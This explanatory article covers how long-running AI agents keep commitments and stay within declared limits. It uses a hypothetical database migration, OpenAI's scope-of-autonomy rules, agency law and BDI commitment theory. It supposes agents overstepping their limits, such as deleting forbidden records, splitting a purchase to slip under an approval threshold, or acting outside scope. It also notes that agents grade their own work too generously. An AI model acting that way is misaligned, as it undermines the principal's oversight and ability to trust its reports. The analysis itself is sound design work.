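# Bounded autonomy for long-running AI agents: continuity, commitments and limits on self-directed action

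## What does it mean for a long-running agent to have bounded autonomy?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly observes its surroundings, decides on a next step and takes it using tools such as a database client, a web browser, a payment account or a command line. An agent is long-running when its task outlasts one sitting or one running process, or involves more text than the model can take into account at once. It has bounded autonomy when it works through such a task with little supervision, keeps the promises it makes, and stays within limits declared by someone with the authority to set them.

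Engineers have already built agents that run for more than a week. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Salesforce that spent ten days reproducing a published machine-learning result while a person attended to it once a day. The session in charge of the work woke 211 times, went through 47 context resets and escalated 25 questions. It used 2,215 hours of processor time, under a cap of 3,000. The paper calls the campaign an existence proof rather than a benchmark, which seems right for a single self-reported run.

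### A five-day job

Suppose a small company has an agent move its customer records to a new database. The agent starts on Monday and must finish by Friday at 18:00. It may spend up to 500 dollars in total and needs approval for any purchase above 50 dollars. It may not delete old records, and it must report each evening. It has also promised the sales team that the old system will stay up until Thursday.

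A human contractor would understand these terms without special training. Most of the difficulty is getting a language model to follow them for five days.

### The parts of an agent and the people around it

A language model alone produces only text. The software around it, the harness, runs its tools, stores its state and manages its turns. In the migration, the harness passes the model's query to the database, returns the answer, and starts the model again on Tuesday morning. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of the literature up to the end of August 2026, treats the model, the harness, the environment and whoever delegates the work as one configured system. Its evidence includes SWE-agent, a coding agent whose performance was shown to depend on the design of its commands and feedback even when the model stayed the same. A test of an agent's obedience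 therefore also tests its harness, and the result may not hold with a different harness.

The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time. Five days of queries, error messages and emails will not fit into it, so the harness uses compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the run with a summary that leaves some details out. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026), a practitioner's survey, describes how goals drift when a harness summarises its own summaries. Nijkamp and colleagues warn that compaction can erase constraints silently. If Wednesday's summary omits the ban on deleting old records, the model no longer has that ban unless the harness keeps a copy elsewhere.

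Two other kinds of record are the checkpoint, a saved state from which an interrupted run may resume, and the trajectory, the full sequence of the agent's observations and actions in one run. An auditor would want to see the trajectory, because a checkpoint can contain enough to restart the migration but omit the purchase that broke a limit.

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts and who may set its limits, here the company. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical work without experiments, separates the principal from the owner, who keeps the agent running and can shut it down. The two may be different parties. If the company rents the agent from a vendor and withdraws the agent's authority on Wednesday, the agent loses its right to act for the company but can keep running on the vendor's servers. The sales team, to which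 the agent has made a promise, could presumably waive that promise but has no say over the spending cap.

The envelope is the whole set of declared limits on an agent's goals, tools, data, spending, side effects and time, together with the occasions when it must ask. Dias Ferreira's term "mandate", an authorization that the principal can revoke, has a similar meaning. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave, uses "scope of autonomy" for an envelope that a user and an assistant agree on. Some limits, such as the 500-dollar cap and the ban on deletion, are standing limits, which hold for the whole run whatever happens to the goal. Even if the migration turns out to be impossible, the agent must not delete the old records.

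### Autonomy, capability and permission

Nijkamp and colleagues define autonomy as the share of decisions an agent takes without a person. Zhu and Cai use the word more narrowly, for sustained goal-directed control in which a system selects and revises actions "under delegated authority". If the migration agent deletes the old records on its own initiative, it has acted with more autonomy under the first definition, but the deletion doesn't count as autonomy under the second because nobody delegated that authority. The first definition is more useful for thinking about limits because it lets an observer measure how much an agent decides alone and then ask separately whether it had the right to.

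An agent can be capable of an action without having permission to take it. The migration agent can very likely write a correct delete command, and its database account may well accept one, because migrations often require broad technical rights, but the agent still has no permission to delete. Zhu and Cai point out that a model can reason well and have no authority to act, and that an institution can give broad credentials to a weak model.

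An agent's autonomy can vary while its capability and permissions stay fixed. The company might let the agent choose the order of the tables and retry failed batches as it sees fit, or it might approve every command in advance. The model, database account and ban on deletion would be the same in both cases.

People often confuse capability or access to tools with autonomy. Zhu and Cai find the public evidence for wider reach (more tools and interfaces) more convincing than the evidence for robust completion, recovery, authorization or independent checking. They call their work a critical review rather than a systematic one, so this is an informed judgement, not a measured trend.

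### From ten minutes to five days

An agent that runs for ten minutes, in Osmani's comparison, can fix a small bug, while one that runs for ten hours can finish a migration that has sat on the backlog for six quarters. What makes the longer run harder to bound is the number of things it outlives. Nijkamp and colleagues write H for the horizon, the length of the trajectory an agent must sustain to reach its goal, and compare it with four other quantities: the size C of the context window, the time P for which a single process or session lasts, the gap A between one look by the principal and the next, and the time F that passes before some component fails. A ten-minute task will usually fit inside all four. The long-horizon setting is the one in which

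C, P, A, F ≪ H

so that the run crosses every threshold many times, often with no person there to deal with it.

During the migration, the agent's context window might fill on Monday afternoon. A restart on Tuesday night might end the process and erase whatever the agent held only in its context. On Wednesday, the new database's import service might fail. The company checks only the evening report, so most of a day can pass before anyone has a chance to notice a mistake.

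Conditions can change while the agent is working. Customers may change their addresses in the old system after the agent has copied their records. Osmani describes a common fault in approval schemes, where the harness saves the agent's state, sends a request and waits, but circumstances have changed slightly by the time someone answers and the agent resumes. Storage that cost 80 dollars when the agent asked may cost 95 when the approval arrives. The agent's permissions can also change if a temporary password expires or the company revises its policy on customer data midweek. Zhu and Cai conclude that an agent that can repeatedly modify live systems needs explicit renewal conditions, revocation, budget limits, checkpoints and audit records.

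Nobody reads each step, either. Osmani calls auditing 24 hours of autonomous activity "a real human-time problem" and adds that models grade their own work too generously. The evening report is weak evidence because the agent writes it. Zhu and Cai call success and compliance "verifiable" only where evidence outside the model's own narrative can settle the matter. For the migration, that evidence might be a count of records in both databases and a statement from the payment account.

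Longer runs also give an agent more chances to break a limit. If an agent succeeds on one run with probability p, and its errors are independent, it succeeds on k runs in a row with probability pᵏ. Zhu and Cai use this formula for repeated attempts at a task, but it also applies to a standing limit within one run, since the agent must respect the limit in every decision the limit covers. An agent that gets 999 in 1,000 such decisions right would get through ten without a breach about 99 percent of the time, and through a thousand about 37 percent of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest why a breach rate that looks negligible in a short test may matter over a week.

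### Kinds of persistence

"Long-running" covers several properties, and an agent can have some without the others. Osmani distinguishes long-horizon reasoning, which depends mostly on the model, from long-running execution, which depends mostly on the harness, and from persistent agency, where an agent keeps an identity and memories beyond any single task. The migration needs a great deal of long-running execution and hardly any persistent agency. Zhu and Cai divide persistence more finely, into six kinds.

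| Kind of persistence | What lasts | In the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | The state of a conversation over several turns | The agent can follow a second message from the sales team without a fresh explanation |
| Task | Work that can pause and resume | Copying restarts at the table where it stopped |
| Episodic memory | Observations and reflections from earlier encounters | The agent has a note that Monday's import failed on accented names |
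| Skill | Procedures from earlier work | A script for cleaning phone numbers remains available |
| Environment | A world that keeps changing, or stays changed, out of the agent's view | Staff edit the old records overnight |
| Authority | Credentials or permission that survive the original interaction | The database password still works on Saturday |

Existing systems show some of these without the others. Generative Agents, a simulation of 25 characters in a small virtual world, combined lasting memories with a lasting environment. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, built a library of executable skills. Commercial coding agents can resume a task. As Zhu and Cai stress, none of this by itself gives an agent a legitimate claim to keep acting.

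It can be dangerous when one kind of persistence lasts longer than another. If the agent keeps its memory but its password expires, the migration stalls until someone renews the password. If the password still works but the agent has lost its memory of the deletion ban, it can delete the records and no longer has the instruction that forbade it. If the password still works on Saturday, after the job has ended, the agent has access it no longer has permission to use.

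### How long agents can work at present

The usual measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times human experts on each task, fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reported that in November 2026 recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. However, METR had cautioned since May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it was then using.

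In its update of 20 November, METR added tasks to the suite that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models did worse on work that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

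A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task in human hours, and METR says explicitly that it is not how long an agent can act alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also excludes work that could be trivially split into independent pieces, so copying a hundred thousand similar records would not count as a long task. The migration takes five days largely because of its waits, its deadline and its promise, and an agent with a much shorter time horizon might manage each piece of it. The metric does not measure whether that agent would still be within its limits on Thursday.

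A 50 percent success rate is also a low standard for an agent working on a company's only customer database. Agents did not reach even that on tasks of a few hours in OpenAI's own research work, which is less tidy than a test suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October they succeeded on 46 percent of tasks that would take a human two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code that serves models to users.

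### Three requirements that can conflict

An agent with bounded autonomy over a long run must do three things. It must continue the task through resets, failures and waits, without abandoning it or declaring it finished too soon. It must keep its commitments, which are goals, promises or obligations that hold until a stated condition releases the agent. Philosophers and computer scientists have long argued over what those conditions should be. Finally, it must stay within its envelope. An action the principal did not permit, such as a sensible but unapproved purchase, is an out-of-authorization action even if it does no harm.

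On an ordinary day the migration agent can satisfy all three. But suppose that at 23:00 on Tuesday the old server is running out of disk space, because every batch the agent copies adds to a log that the database must keep until the migration ends. If the disk fills, the old system goes down and the promise to the sales team is broken. More storage costs 80 dollars. The agent has spent only 120 of its 500 dollars, but a purchase of that size needs approval and the approver is asleep. Deleting old records that already exist in the new database would free the space at no cost, but the company has forbidden it. Splitting the purchase into two of 40 dollars would keep each one below the approval threshold. Zhu and Cai warn about such sequences, in which every call is permissible but the total is not.

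The agent can still pause the copying, send the request for approval and put the problem in its report. This keeps the old system up and respects every limit, but it delays the work by a night and may mean missing the Friday deadline. An agent under strong pressure to finish may not choose this, since it is the only one of these options that slows the task down.

Suppose the log keeps growing after the pause, perhaps because staff in another time zone are still entering orders. Then nothing the agent is allowed to do on its own will keep the old system up until Thursday, and if no approval comes, it must either break its promise or exceed its limits. If it stays within its limits, the system will go down, and the most it can do for the sales team is warn them beforehand.

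## What should a statement of an agent's limits contain?

The company could have settled Tuesday night's disk problem on Monday with one more instruction, such as permission to spend up to 100 dollars on storage if nobody answers within an hour, but it didn't think of one. Anyone who writes down an agent's limits has to decide which situations to cover and what the agent should do in all the others.

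### OpenAI's scope of autonomy

OpenAI has published a template for a statement of an agent's limits. On 12 September 2025, after releasing an agent that could take actions in the world, the company added a rule titled "Act within an agreed-upon scope of autonomy" to its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) compare the assistant to a consultant whose scope of work covers only what the client has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. The account below follows the 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025).

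An assistant that asked before every step of booking a trip would be useless, so OpenAI accepts that it must sometimes act alone. But the user and the assistant must share a clear understanding of the scope of its autonomy. The scope defines which sub-goals the assistant may pursue. For the migration, these might include copying tables and correcting badly formatted phone numbers, but presumably not redesigning the company's customer database. The scope also defines acceptable side effects, such as the time and money the assistant may spend and the data it may use, and how to weigh them against each other. If a faster import costs 45 dollars and saves a day, the agent needs to know whether the company considers the day worth the money. The scope also defines when the assistant must pause for clarification or approval.

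The agreement on an agent's limits may come from a product setting, as when a programmer lets a coding assistant apply its changes directly. Otherwise the assistant can propose one. In OpenAI's example, a user tells the assistant to go ahead and book everything for a business trip to London. Before booking, the assistant lists the bookings it plans to make, proposes a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit, neither of which the user had mentioned, and invites corrections.

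OpenAI wants a scope to be narrow, and likens this to least privilege, the computer security principle that a program should get only the access its job requires. A related approach, capability-based security, gives a program a separate permission for each thing it may use, instead of one account with access to everything. The migration agent would ideally get an account that can read the old database and write to the new one but cannot delete anything. A scope can also be too narrow. OpenAI warns that users who must confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything.

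Once the parties have agreed on a scope, "no exceptions apply", even if an action outside it seems to be in the user's best interest. If the agent can't finish the task within the scope, or a broader one would give much better results, it must tell the user and ask for approval. This rules out the 80-dollar storage purchase on Tuesday night. The rule is strict because an exception for well-meant oversteps would depend on the agent's own view of what is good for the user, and an agent that has misjudged the user's interests will also misjudge whether the exception applies.

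Every scope must include a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the agent stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. A forgotten agent therefore loses its permission without anyone having to withdraw it, even if its database password still works.

Some activities are off limits unless the instructions explicitly authorise them. OpenAI's examples are hacking, deception, acquiring resources, creating sub-agents and self-modification. Several of these would let an agent do more than its principal knows about, which makes a wrong guess about permission unusually hard to correct. Any sub-agents the assistant does create must work within the same scope.

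### Side effects, and the revision of October 2026

Under a companion rule, an assistant acting within its scope should keep side effects few, especially irreversible ones, and in proportion to the goal. It should prefer changes it can reverse itself to ones the user would have to reverse. Before an irreversible step, it should prepare for a crash or an order to stop halfway, for example by making a backup, trying a dry run or writing down how to undo the work. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the assistant to delete six months of promotional emails, and it offers to archive them instead.

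When preferences remain unclear, the assistant may make a reasonable assumption if the result would be acceptable under all plausible interpretations and carries no significant unapproved risk. It must also treat side effects as real, even when the situation looks like a simulation or a test.

OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), which summarises the changelog, the new version makes the side-effect rule a user-level principle and gives clearer guidance on authorization and trade-offs. The rule was previously root-level, so neither developers nor users could override it. Users can explicitly override a user-level principle, so the company could now tell its migration agent to give side effects less weight than OpenAI's default.

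In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator thezvi regrets the demotion but reports the view that it changes nothing in practice, given what users could already permit. The duty to treat side effects as real is still at root level. The revision also adds a note that the model should not use delegation or indirect action to get around a restriction.

It is harder to tell whether the scope rule itself has changed. OpenAI mentions no change to it in its notes on the revisions between October 2025 and August 2026. Its note on the October rewrite, which appears in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), mentions the revised guidance on side effects but not the scope rule. Because the notes are so short, the omission is weak evidence that the wording is unchanged. In any case, CNA reports in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* that the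 company acknowledged its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

### The migration as a record

OpenAI asks for scopes in a semi-structured format so that the platform can validate, enforce and audit them. Its example record has five fields, which might be filled in like this for the migration.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| allowed_tools | Clients for the old and new databases; the import service; email to the project lead and the sales team; the payment account |
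| latest_time | Friday, 18:00 |
| max_cost | 500 dollars |
| tool_constraints | Old database: no deletion of records. Payment account: approval for any purchase above 50 dollars |
| additional_details | Copy all customer records to the new database. Report every evening. The sales team has a promise that the old system will stay up until Thursday |

This record is already better than instructions in a conversation, because the harness can show the record to the model again after every compaction. OpenAI notes that in a long ChatGPT conversation, the user may not know which parts the model can still see.

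A scope has to define sub-goals and the occasions when the assistant must pause, but OpenAI's five fields include none for either. These end up in the free text or attached to a tool, as the approval threshold is here. Software can compare a purchase with max_cost, but a person or another model has to decide whether a step serves a goal described in a sentence.

The field latest_time sets both the deadline for the work and the time when the agent's permission ends. If both are 18:00 on Friday, an agent with two tables left to move must stop with the company's customer records split between two databases. A sensible company would let the permission run past the deadline, perhaps until midnight on Friday, and say what the agent may do in between.

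The entry under max_cost is ambiguous too. OpenAI points out that generating text can itself cost the user money, so the 500 dollars may or may not include the cost of running the model. It is also unclear what counts as deleting. If the agent corrects a misspelt address in the old database, it keeps the record but erases the earlier address.

The hardest gap concerns things the company never thought about. Suppose the import service matches fields by name, and the old database has a field called "tel" where the new one has "phone". The agent could rename the old field with one command from an allowed tool. This costs nothing, deletes nothing and is easy to reverse. But the agent doesn't know that the company's billing program reads "tel" every night and will fail if the field is gone.

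No entry in the record covers this case. The side-effect rule works better because it favours the action with the least outside impact. Here, the agent could translate the name in its import script without changing the old database. But an agent will look for this option only if it suspects that another program might depend on the field.

The record doesn't mention renaming. This could mean that anything the company didn't list is forbidden, or that the agent may take any ordinary step that serves the goal and breaks no stated limit. Parts of the Spec point to the second reading. OpenAI expects assistants to fill in missing details, accepts implicit agreement, and lists activities that need explicit authorization, which would be unnecessary if everything unmentioned needed it. The rule against exceptions is therefore less rigid than it sounds, because the agent must stay within its scope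 but has to work out part of the boundary itself. Researchers who build tests of obedience also have to choose a reading before they can count breaches.

### An envelope is a set of trajectories

A more exact definition helps to separate the limits that a record can express from those it can't. Write a trajectory as

τ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₙ, aₙ)

where each o is an observation, including the time on the clock, and each a is an action. Let T be the set of all possible trajectories. An envelope E is a subset of T, and an agent has stayed within its limits if the trajectory of its run belongs to E. Permission then depends on history. After a history h, the agent may take action a only if h followed by a is still in E.

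A list of permitted actions is much simpler. It is a fixed set L, and the envelope it describes contains every trajectory made up entirely of actions on the list:

E(L) = {τ : aᵢ ∈ L for every i}

No list of this kind can express the migration's budget. Suppose one could. A single purchase of 40 dollars is well within 500 dollars, so that purchase must be on the list. But a trajectory in which the agent makes the same purchase 13 times also consists entirely of listed actions, and it costs 520 dollars. Removing the purchase from the list would forbid the first one as well. The list applies to each action separately, while the budget is a condition on their sum, where c(a) is the cost of action a:

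c(a₁) + c(a₂) + … + c(aₙ) ≤ 500

A deadline causes the same trouble, because the same action, such as copying a table, is permitted at 17:59 and forbidden at 18:01. Someone could write a time into every entry, but the list would then specify times as well as actions.

A simple program can check both limits before each action by keeping a running total and reading a clock. *Setting Limits*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, describes caps on a run's total time, messages, turns, tokens (the small units of text that models process) and cost. A developer can apply them to a single test item, a block of code or a whole agent. When a test item reaches its cap, the software ends it early without an error, and the result nearly always counts as incorrect. That is acceptable in a test, but a migration that hits its cap leaves a half-filled database, which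 is another reason to plan for what happens when an agent is stopped.

Unlike a list, a budget also limits actions that nobody foresaw. An agent that finds a new way to spend money can still spend only 500 dollars. But a budget does little to prevent a disastrous action that costs almost nothing, such as deleting every customer record, so the company also needs to prohibit that action outright. It also needs to decide which purchases to add together when it sets an approval threshold. A threshold on the total spent for one purpose in one day would catch the split storage purchase from Tuesday night, which a threshold on single purchases misses.

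The definition also separates prohibitions from duties. Once an agent deletes an old record, its trajectory has left E permanently, even if the record is later restored from a backup. Computer scientists call this kind of limit a safety property. An agent can always comply with a prohibition by doing nothing, but doing nothing breaks a duty such as reporting every evening. OpenAI tells its models to default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict, which works largely because most root-level rules are prohibitions. An envelope with many duties may leave an agent with no permitted action. The company running the agent can avoid this by having the harness send a short notice if the agent has stopped and can't write the report itself.

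Finally, a trajectory contains only what the agent observes and does. If the billing program fails and nobody tells the agent, the failure does not appear in the trajectory. A limit such as "do not break other programs" is therefore impossible to check from the trajectory alone, whereas "do not change the structure of the old database" is easy to check. The second rule also forbids some harmless changes, but that seems acceptable for an agent that works unattended for days.

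### How the law fills the gaps

The law of agency, which governs those who act on another's behalf, has a method for dealing with incomplete instructions. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's influential summary of American common law, bases an agent's actual authority on what the principal has communicated, as the agent reasonably understands it. Some of that authority is express, as when the principal tells the agent to copy the customer records. The rest is implied, and includes doing whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives.

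A human contractor hired for the migration would have implied authority to create temporary tables, retry failed batches and write a script for phone numbers, even if the contract mentioned none of these. Authority to rename the "tel" field is more doubtful. A contractor who knew that the billing program used the field could not reasonably believe that the company wanted it renamed, and an experienced one would check before renaming it. What is reasonable depends on what the agent knows when it acts, so something it learns during the task can reduce its authority.

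The common law also gives an agent more latitude in an emergency than OpenAI's scope rule does. It has traditionally allowed an agent to take reasonable steps to prevent serious loss when the danger is unforeseen and the principal can't be reached. A contractor who spent 80 dollars at 23:00 to keep the old system running could defend the purchase on that basis, but the defence might fail because the company had anticipated purchases of that size and required approval for them. Under the scope rule, the agent would have no defence.

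The law also protects third parties. If the company's conduct leads a storage supplier to reasonably believe that the buyer may place orders, an order can bind the company even if it never gave the buyer permission. Lawyers call this apparent authority. It gives the company a reason to limit the payment account as well as the agent's instructions.

The analogy with human agents has limits. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent, so these doctrines don't apply directly to the migration agent. Implied authority also depends on the principal and agent sharing customs and common sense. A language model often understands custom well, but it can make mistakes that no contractor would make, and compaction may remove the fact that made an action unreasonable.

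A human agent who oversteps can be fired or have to pay damages, but neither penalty does much to deter a model. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that the usual remedies for an unfaithful agent (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) may not work well when the agent makes opaque decisions at great speed and scale. Mistakes can also spread further. A contractor's misreading affects one client, but if a model tends to misread a certain kind of instruction, every company that uses it may have the same problem in the same week.

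### Fixed scopes or good judgement

The law relies on a reasonable agent to fill the gaps. Developers disagree about how far an AI agent should do so.

The main argument for a fixed, recorded scope is that it can be checked. A company can compare the record with a trajectory, and a platform can enforce parts of it without trusting the model. A limit of 500 dollars means the same on Friday as it did on Monday. A record is also harder for the agent to argue with. OpenAI tells its models not to let lower-level content, including their own earlier messages, influence how they interpret higher-level principles. Three pages of an agent's own notes on the urgency of Friday's deadline are that sort of content. The migration record showed the weaknesses of a fixed scope. No one can foresee everything, and an agent that treats every omission as a ban will ask too many questions.

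In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement, and explaining its reasons, to imposing strict rules. It grants that rules are more predictable and easier to evaluate, but argues that they don't cover every situation and that following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. Anthropic also worries that a model trained to follow a rule even when it helps nobody might come to behave as though protecting itself mattered more than the person it is supposed to help.

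Anthropic's constitution also limits Claude's use of judgement. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, and it says Claude should not take high-stakes autonomous actions that its principals have forbidden or would forbid if asked. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to ask a person questions while continuing other work, and should be most willing to pause just before a destructive step. The "would forbid if asked" test resembles implied authority but is looser, because it depends on whether the principal would object to the action rather than on whether the agent has reason to think the principal wants it.

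The two approaches overlap more than this suggests. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to exercise good judgement where their instructions give no guidance, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. CNA thought the update echoed Anthropic's written constitution. However, thezvi thinks the contrast has, if anything, widened, because OpenAI still states principles and rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue.

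An agent may see a helpful action that nobody has mentioned. On Wednesday, for example, the migration agent finds that the nightly backup of the old database has been off for two months. It can turn the backup back on with one command.

Under OpenAI's rules, an assistant may pursue only goals that its instructions state or logically require. In OpenAI's example, a user has fallen out with a colleague, and the assistant may suggest what to write but must never message the colleague itself. By the same rule, an agent asked to copy a company's records to a new database should not restore the company's backup routine, which is outside the task. It should leave the setting alone and tell the company. The task does cover making one backup before the final switch to the new database, because a careful worker takes that precaution before an irreversible step.

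An agent that finds a company's backup turned off might reasonably turn it back on and mention it in the evening report, since most companies would be glad to have their backups running again, the change is easy to reverse, and the stakes look low. Another agent might ask first. Anthropic's principles allow either course, so the company could not predict which it would get.

Asking seems right here because the old server nearly ran out of disk space on Tuesday. Someone may have turned the backup off for that reason, and a new backup file could take the whole system down. An agent whose context has been compacted since Tuesday might not make the connection. Putting the question in the evening report takes one sentence and delays the work by a few hours.

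If the old disk shows signs of failing at 02:00 and nobody answers, the company could lose its customer records by waiting. An agent with good judgement would then do better than one with a strict scope. The gap is smaller than it seems, because the agent with the strict scope can still copy the most endangered tables next, which is the job it was given. Sometimes nothing within the scope helps, nobody is available and the loss is serious, and following OpenAI's rule then means accepting the loss. Such cases are probably much rarer than cases like the backup, in which an agent has a good idea but lacks one relevant fact.

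The company can reduce its dependence on either approach by telling the agent how to treat actions the record doesn't mention. It might add this line: "You may take an action not mentioned here if it affects only files and tables you created for this job and you can undo it yourself. Propose anything else in the evening report." The agent would then have to propose both renaming "tel" and restoring the backup before doing either. It would also have to propose many actions that would obviously be approved, and by Thursday the person who reads the reports may be approving proposals without much thought.

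## What is a commitment, and when may an agent drop one?

The company's record covers what the migration agent may do, but not when it may give up. If the import service fails for the third time on Wednesday, the agent could wait, look for another route or tell the company that it can't finish by Friday. Besides the goal of finishing by Friday, the agent has a promise to keep and a ban to respect, and a different condition should release it from each of the three. The main theories of such conditions predate agents built on language models by decades, and whether these models behave as the theories require is a separate, empirical question.

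### Why a planner with limited time needs intentions

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave the best-known account of intention in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He argued that an intention settles a question, which neither a desire nor a belief about how to satisfy it can do, though many philosophers had treated an intention as a combination of the two. The migration agent might see merit in copying either the largest table or the oldest one first. Once it intends to start with the largest, it stops comparing the two and works out how to copy that table.

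An agent with an intention also resists reconsidering it. The agent doesn't reopen the choice after every batch, though it should if it learns that the largest table is locked. The intention rules out incompatible options, such as taking the new database offline for tuning during copying. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) adds two more of Bratman's requirements. The agent has to look for a way to carry out its intention, and it has to notice whether its attempts succeed so that it can try again if they fail.

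An agent needs commitments because its time to calculate is limited. The world may change before it finishes working out the best action, so it can't start afresh at every moment, as a planner with unlimited time could. Commitments also let the agent and other people make later plans around what it has already decided. The drawback is that the agent will sometimes stick to a plan that a fresh calculation would reject. Bratman thought this acceptable if the habit of not reconsidering serves the agent well overall.

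### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), turned this idea into logic by stating when an agent can drop a goal. Their main definition is that of a persistent goal. In the notation of Creel and colleagues, slightly rearranged, an agent x has a persistent goal φ if

P-GOAL(x, φ) ≡ BEL(x, ¬φ) ∧ CHOOSE(x, LATER φ) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, φ) ∨ BEL(x, □¬φ), ¬CHOOSE(x, LATER φ))

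BEL stands for what the agent believes, and CHOOSE for what is true in every future it has chosen to aim for. LATER φ means φ is false now but will become true, and □¬φ means φ is false from now on. BEFORE(a, b) means that if b ever becomes true, a becomes true first.

In words, the agent believes that φ is not yet true, has chosen φ as a goal, and will not give up that goal until it believes that φ is true or never will be. The migration agent may therefore stop only once it believes that all the records are in the new database or that they can never get there, even if the work becomes tedious or another task looks more rewarding.

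Cohen and Levesque also define a goal that is relative to a reason q. The agent may drop such a goal if it believes q is false, BEL(x, ¬q), as well as under the two conditions in the definition. If the company wanted the new database only because the old supplier was closing, and the supplier then announces that it will stay open, the agent may drop the migration even though it is still possible. Losing the reason only permits the agent to drop the goal, whereas believing φ impossible requires it to, because in this logic an agent can choose only among futures it believes possible.

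Munindar Singh, a computer scientist, objected in 1992 that an agent can satisfy the theory without doing anything. His argument, which Creel and colleagues retell, starts from the theory's assumption that no agent keeps a goal forever. Suppose the migration agent never comes to believe that its goal is impossible before dropping it, and is always right when it believes that the records have arrived. It must eventually drop the goal, and it can do so only after it believes that the records have arrived. Since that belief is true, the records must arrive, even if the agent has been idle all week.

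Creel and colleagues block the proof by assuming that agents do not procrastinate forever. Unless the agent comes to see its goal as impossible, it must eventually form a plan that it believes it is carrying out. The objection also applies to real systems. An agent that still lists the migration as its goal on Thursday, but has done no work on it since Tuesday, satisfies the definition of a persistent goal.

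### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

Cohen and Levesque built intention out of belief and choice. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) instead treats belief, desire and intention (BDI) all as basic attitudes. The designer can then decide how firmly an agent holds its intentions, and the paper describes three strategies.

| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until | If the agent stops believing the migration is possible | If the agent gives up the migration as a goal but still thinks it possible |
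|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | It carries on | It carries on |
| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible | It stops | It carries on |
| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | It stops, because in this theory a goal must seem achievable | It stops |

A designer can also mix these strategies. Rao and Georgeff are particularly interested in an agent that is open-minded about ends but single-minded about means. The migration agent would then let the company change the goal, but would keep its chosen import method as long as that method still looked workable.

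Rao and Georgeff also assume that every intention ends at some point, and from this they prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded. They don't prove that the belief is true, so the agent may stop with records still missing.

An agent with single-minded commitment may drop a goal because compacting its memory removed its reason to think the goal was possible. Cohen and Levesque require an agent to believe an unachieved goal is impossible before dropping it, but Rao and Georgeff let a single-minded agent drop it as soon as the agent no longer believes it is possible. Suppose the agent found a workaround for the import service on Tuesday, but Wednesday's summary omits it. The agent may then have no reason to believe it can finish by Friday, so it may stop even though nothing outside its memory has changed. One of Rao and Georgeff's proofs that a single-minded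 agent will reach its goal assumes that the agent does not forget such beliefs as it acts.

Rao and Georgeff also criticise Cohen and Levesque's theory because, under it, an agent that is certain, now and always, that an action has some side effect must also intend that side effect. The standard example is a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and knows it will hurt, but does not intend the pain. Similarly, the migration agent knows that copying makes the old server's log grow. If it intended that growth, it would have a reason to resist an engineer who found a way to keep the log small.

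### How often to reconsider

These definitions leave open how often an agent should stop to check whether its plan still makes sense. In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) built a simulated robot in a changing, unpredictable world to test different policies. They expected the best policy to depend largely on the robot's world.

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), using a simplified Tileworld. Their agent moved around a grid with obstacles and scored points by reaching holes, which appeared and disappeared over time. They measured its effectiveness as its score divided by the total value of the holes that had appeared. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, how long the agent took to make a plan, and how much of a plan it carried out before reconsidering. A bold agent finished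 each plan before making another, while a cautious one reconsidered after every step.

Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent so much time planning. Cautious agents tended to do better when the world changed quickly, because they noticed when a hole had disappeared or a better one had appeared. Shorter planning times also favoured caution.

A rough calculation shows why. If a hole is n steps away, each step takes one unit of time and making a plan takes p units, the bold agent arrives after n + p units and the cautious one after n(p + 1). With ten steps and a planning time of two, the bold agent takes 12 units and the cautious one takes 30. But if the hole disappears after the third step, the bold agent still walks the remaining seven steps to where it was. If planning takes no time, both agents need ten units, even though the cautious one replans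 at every step.

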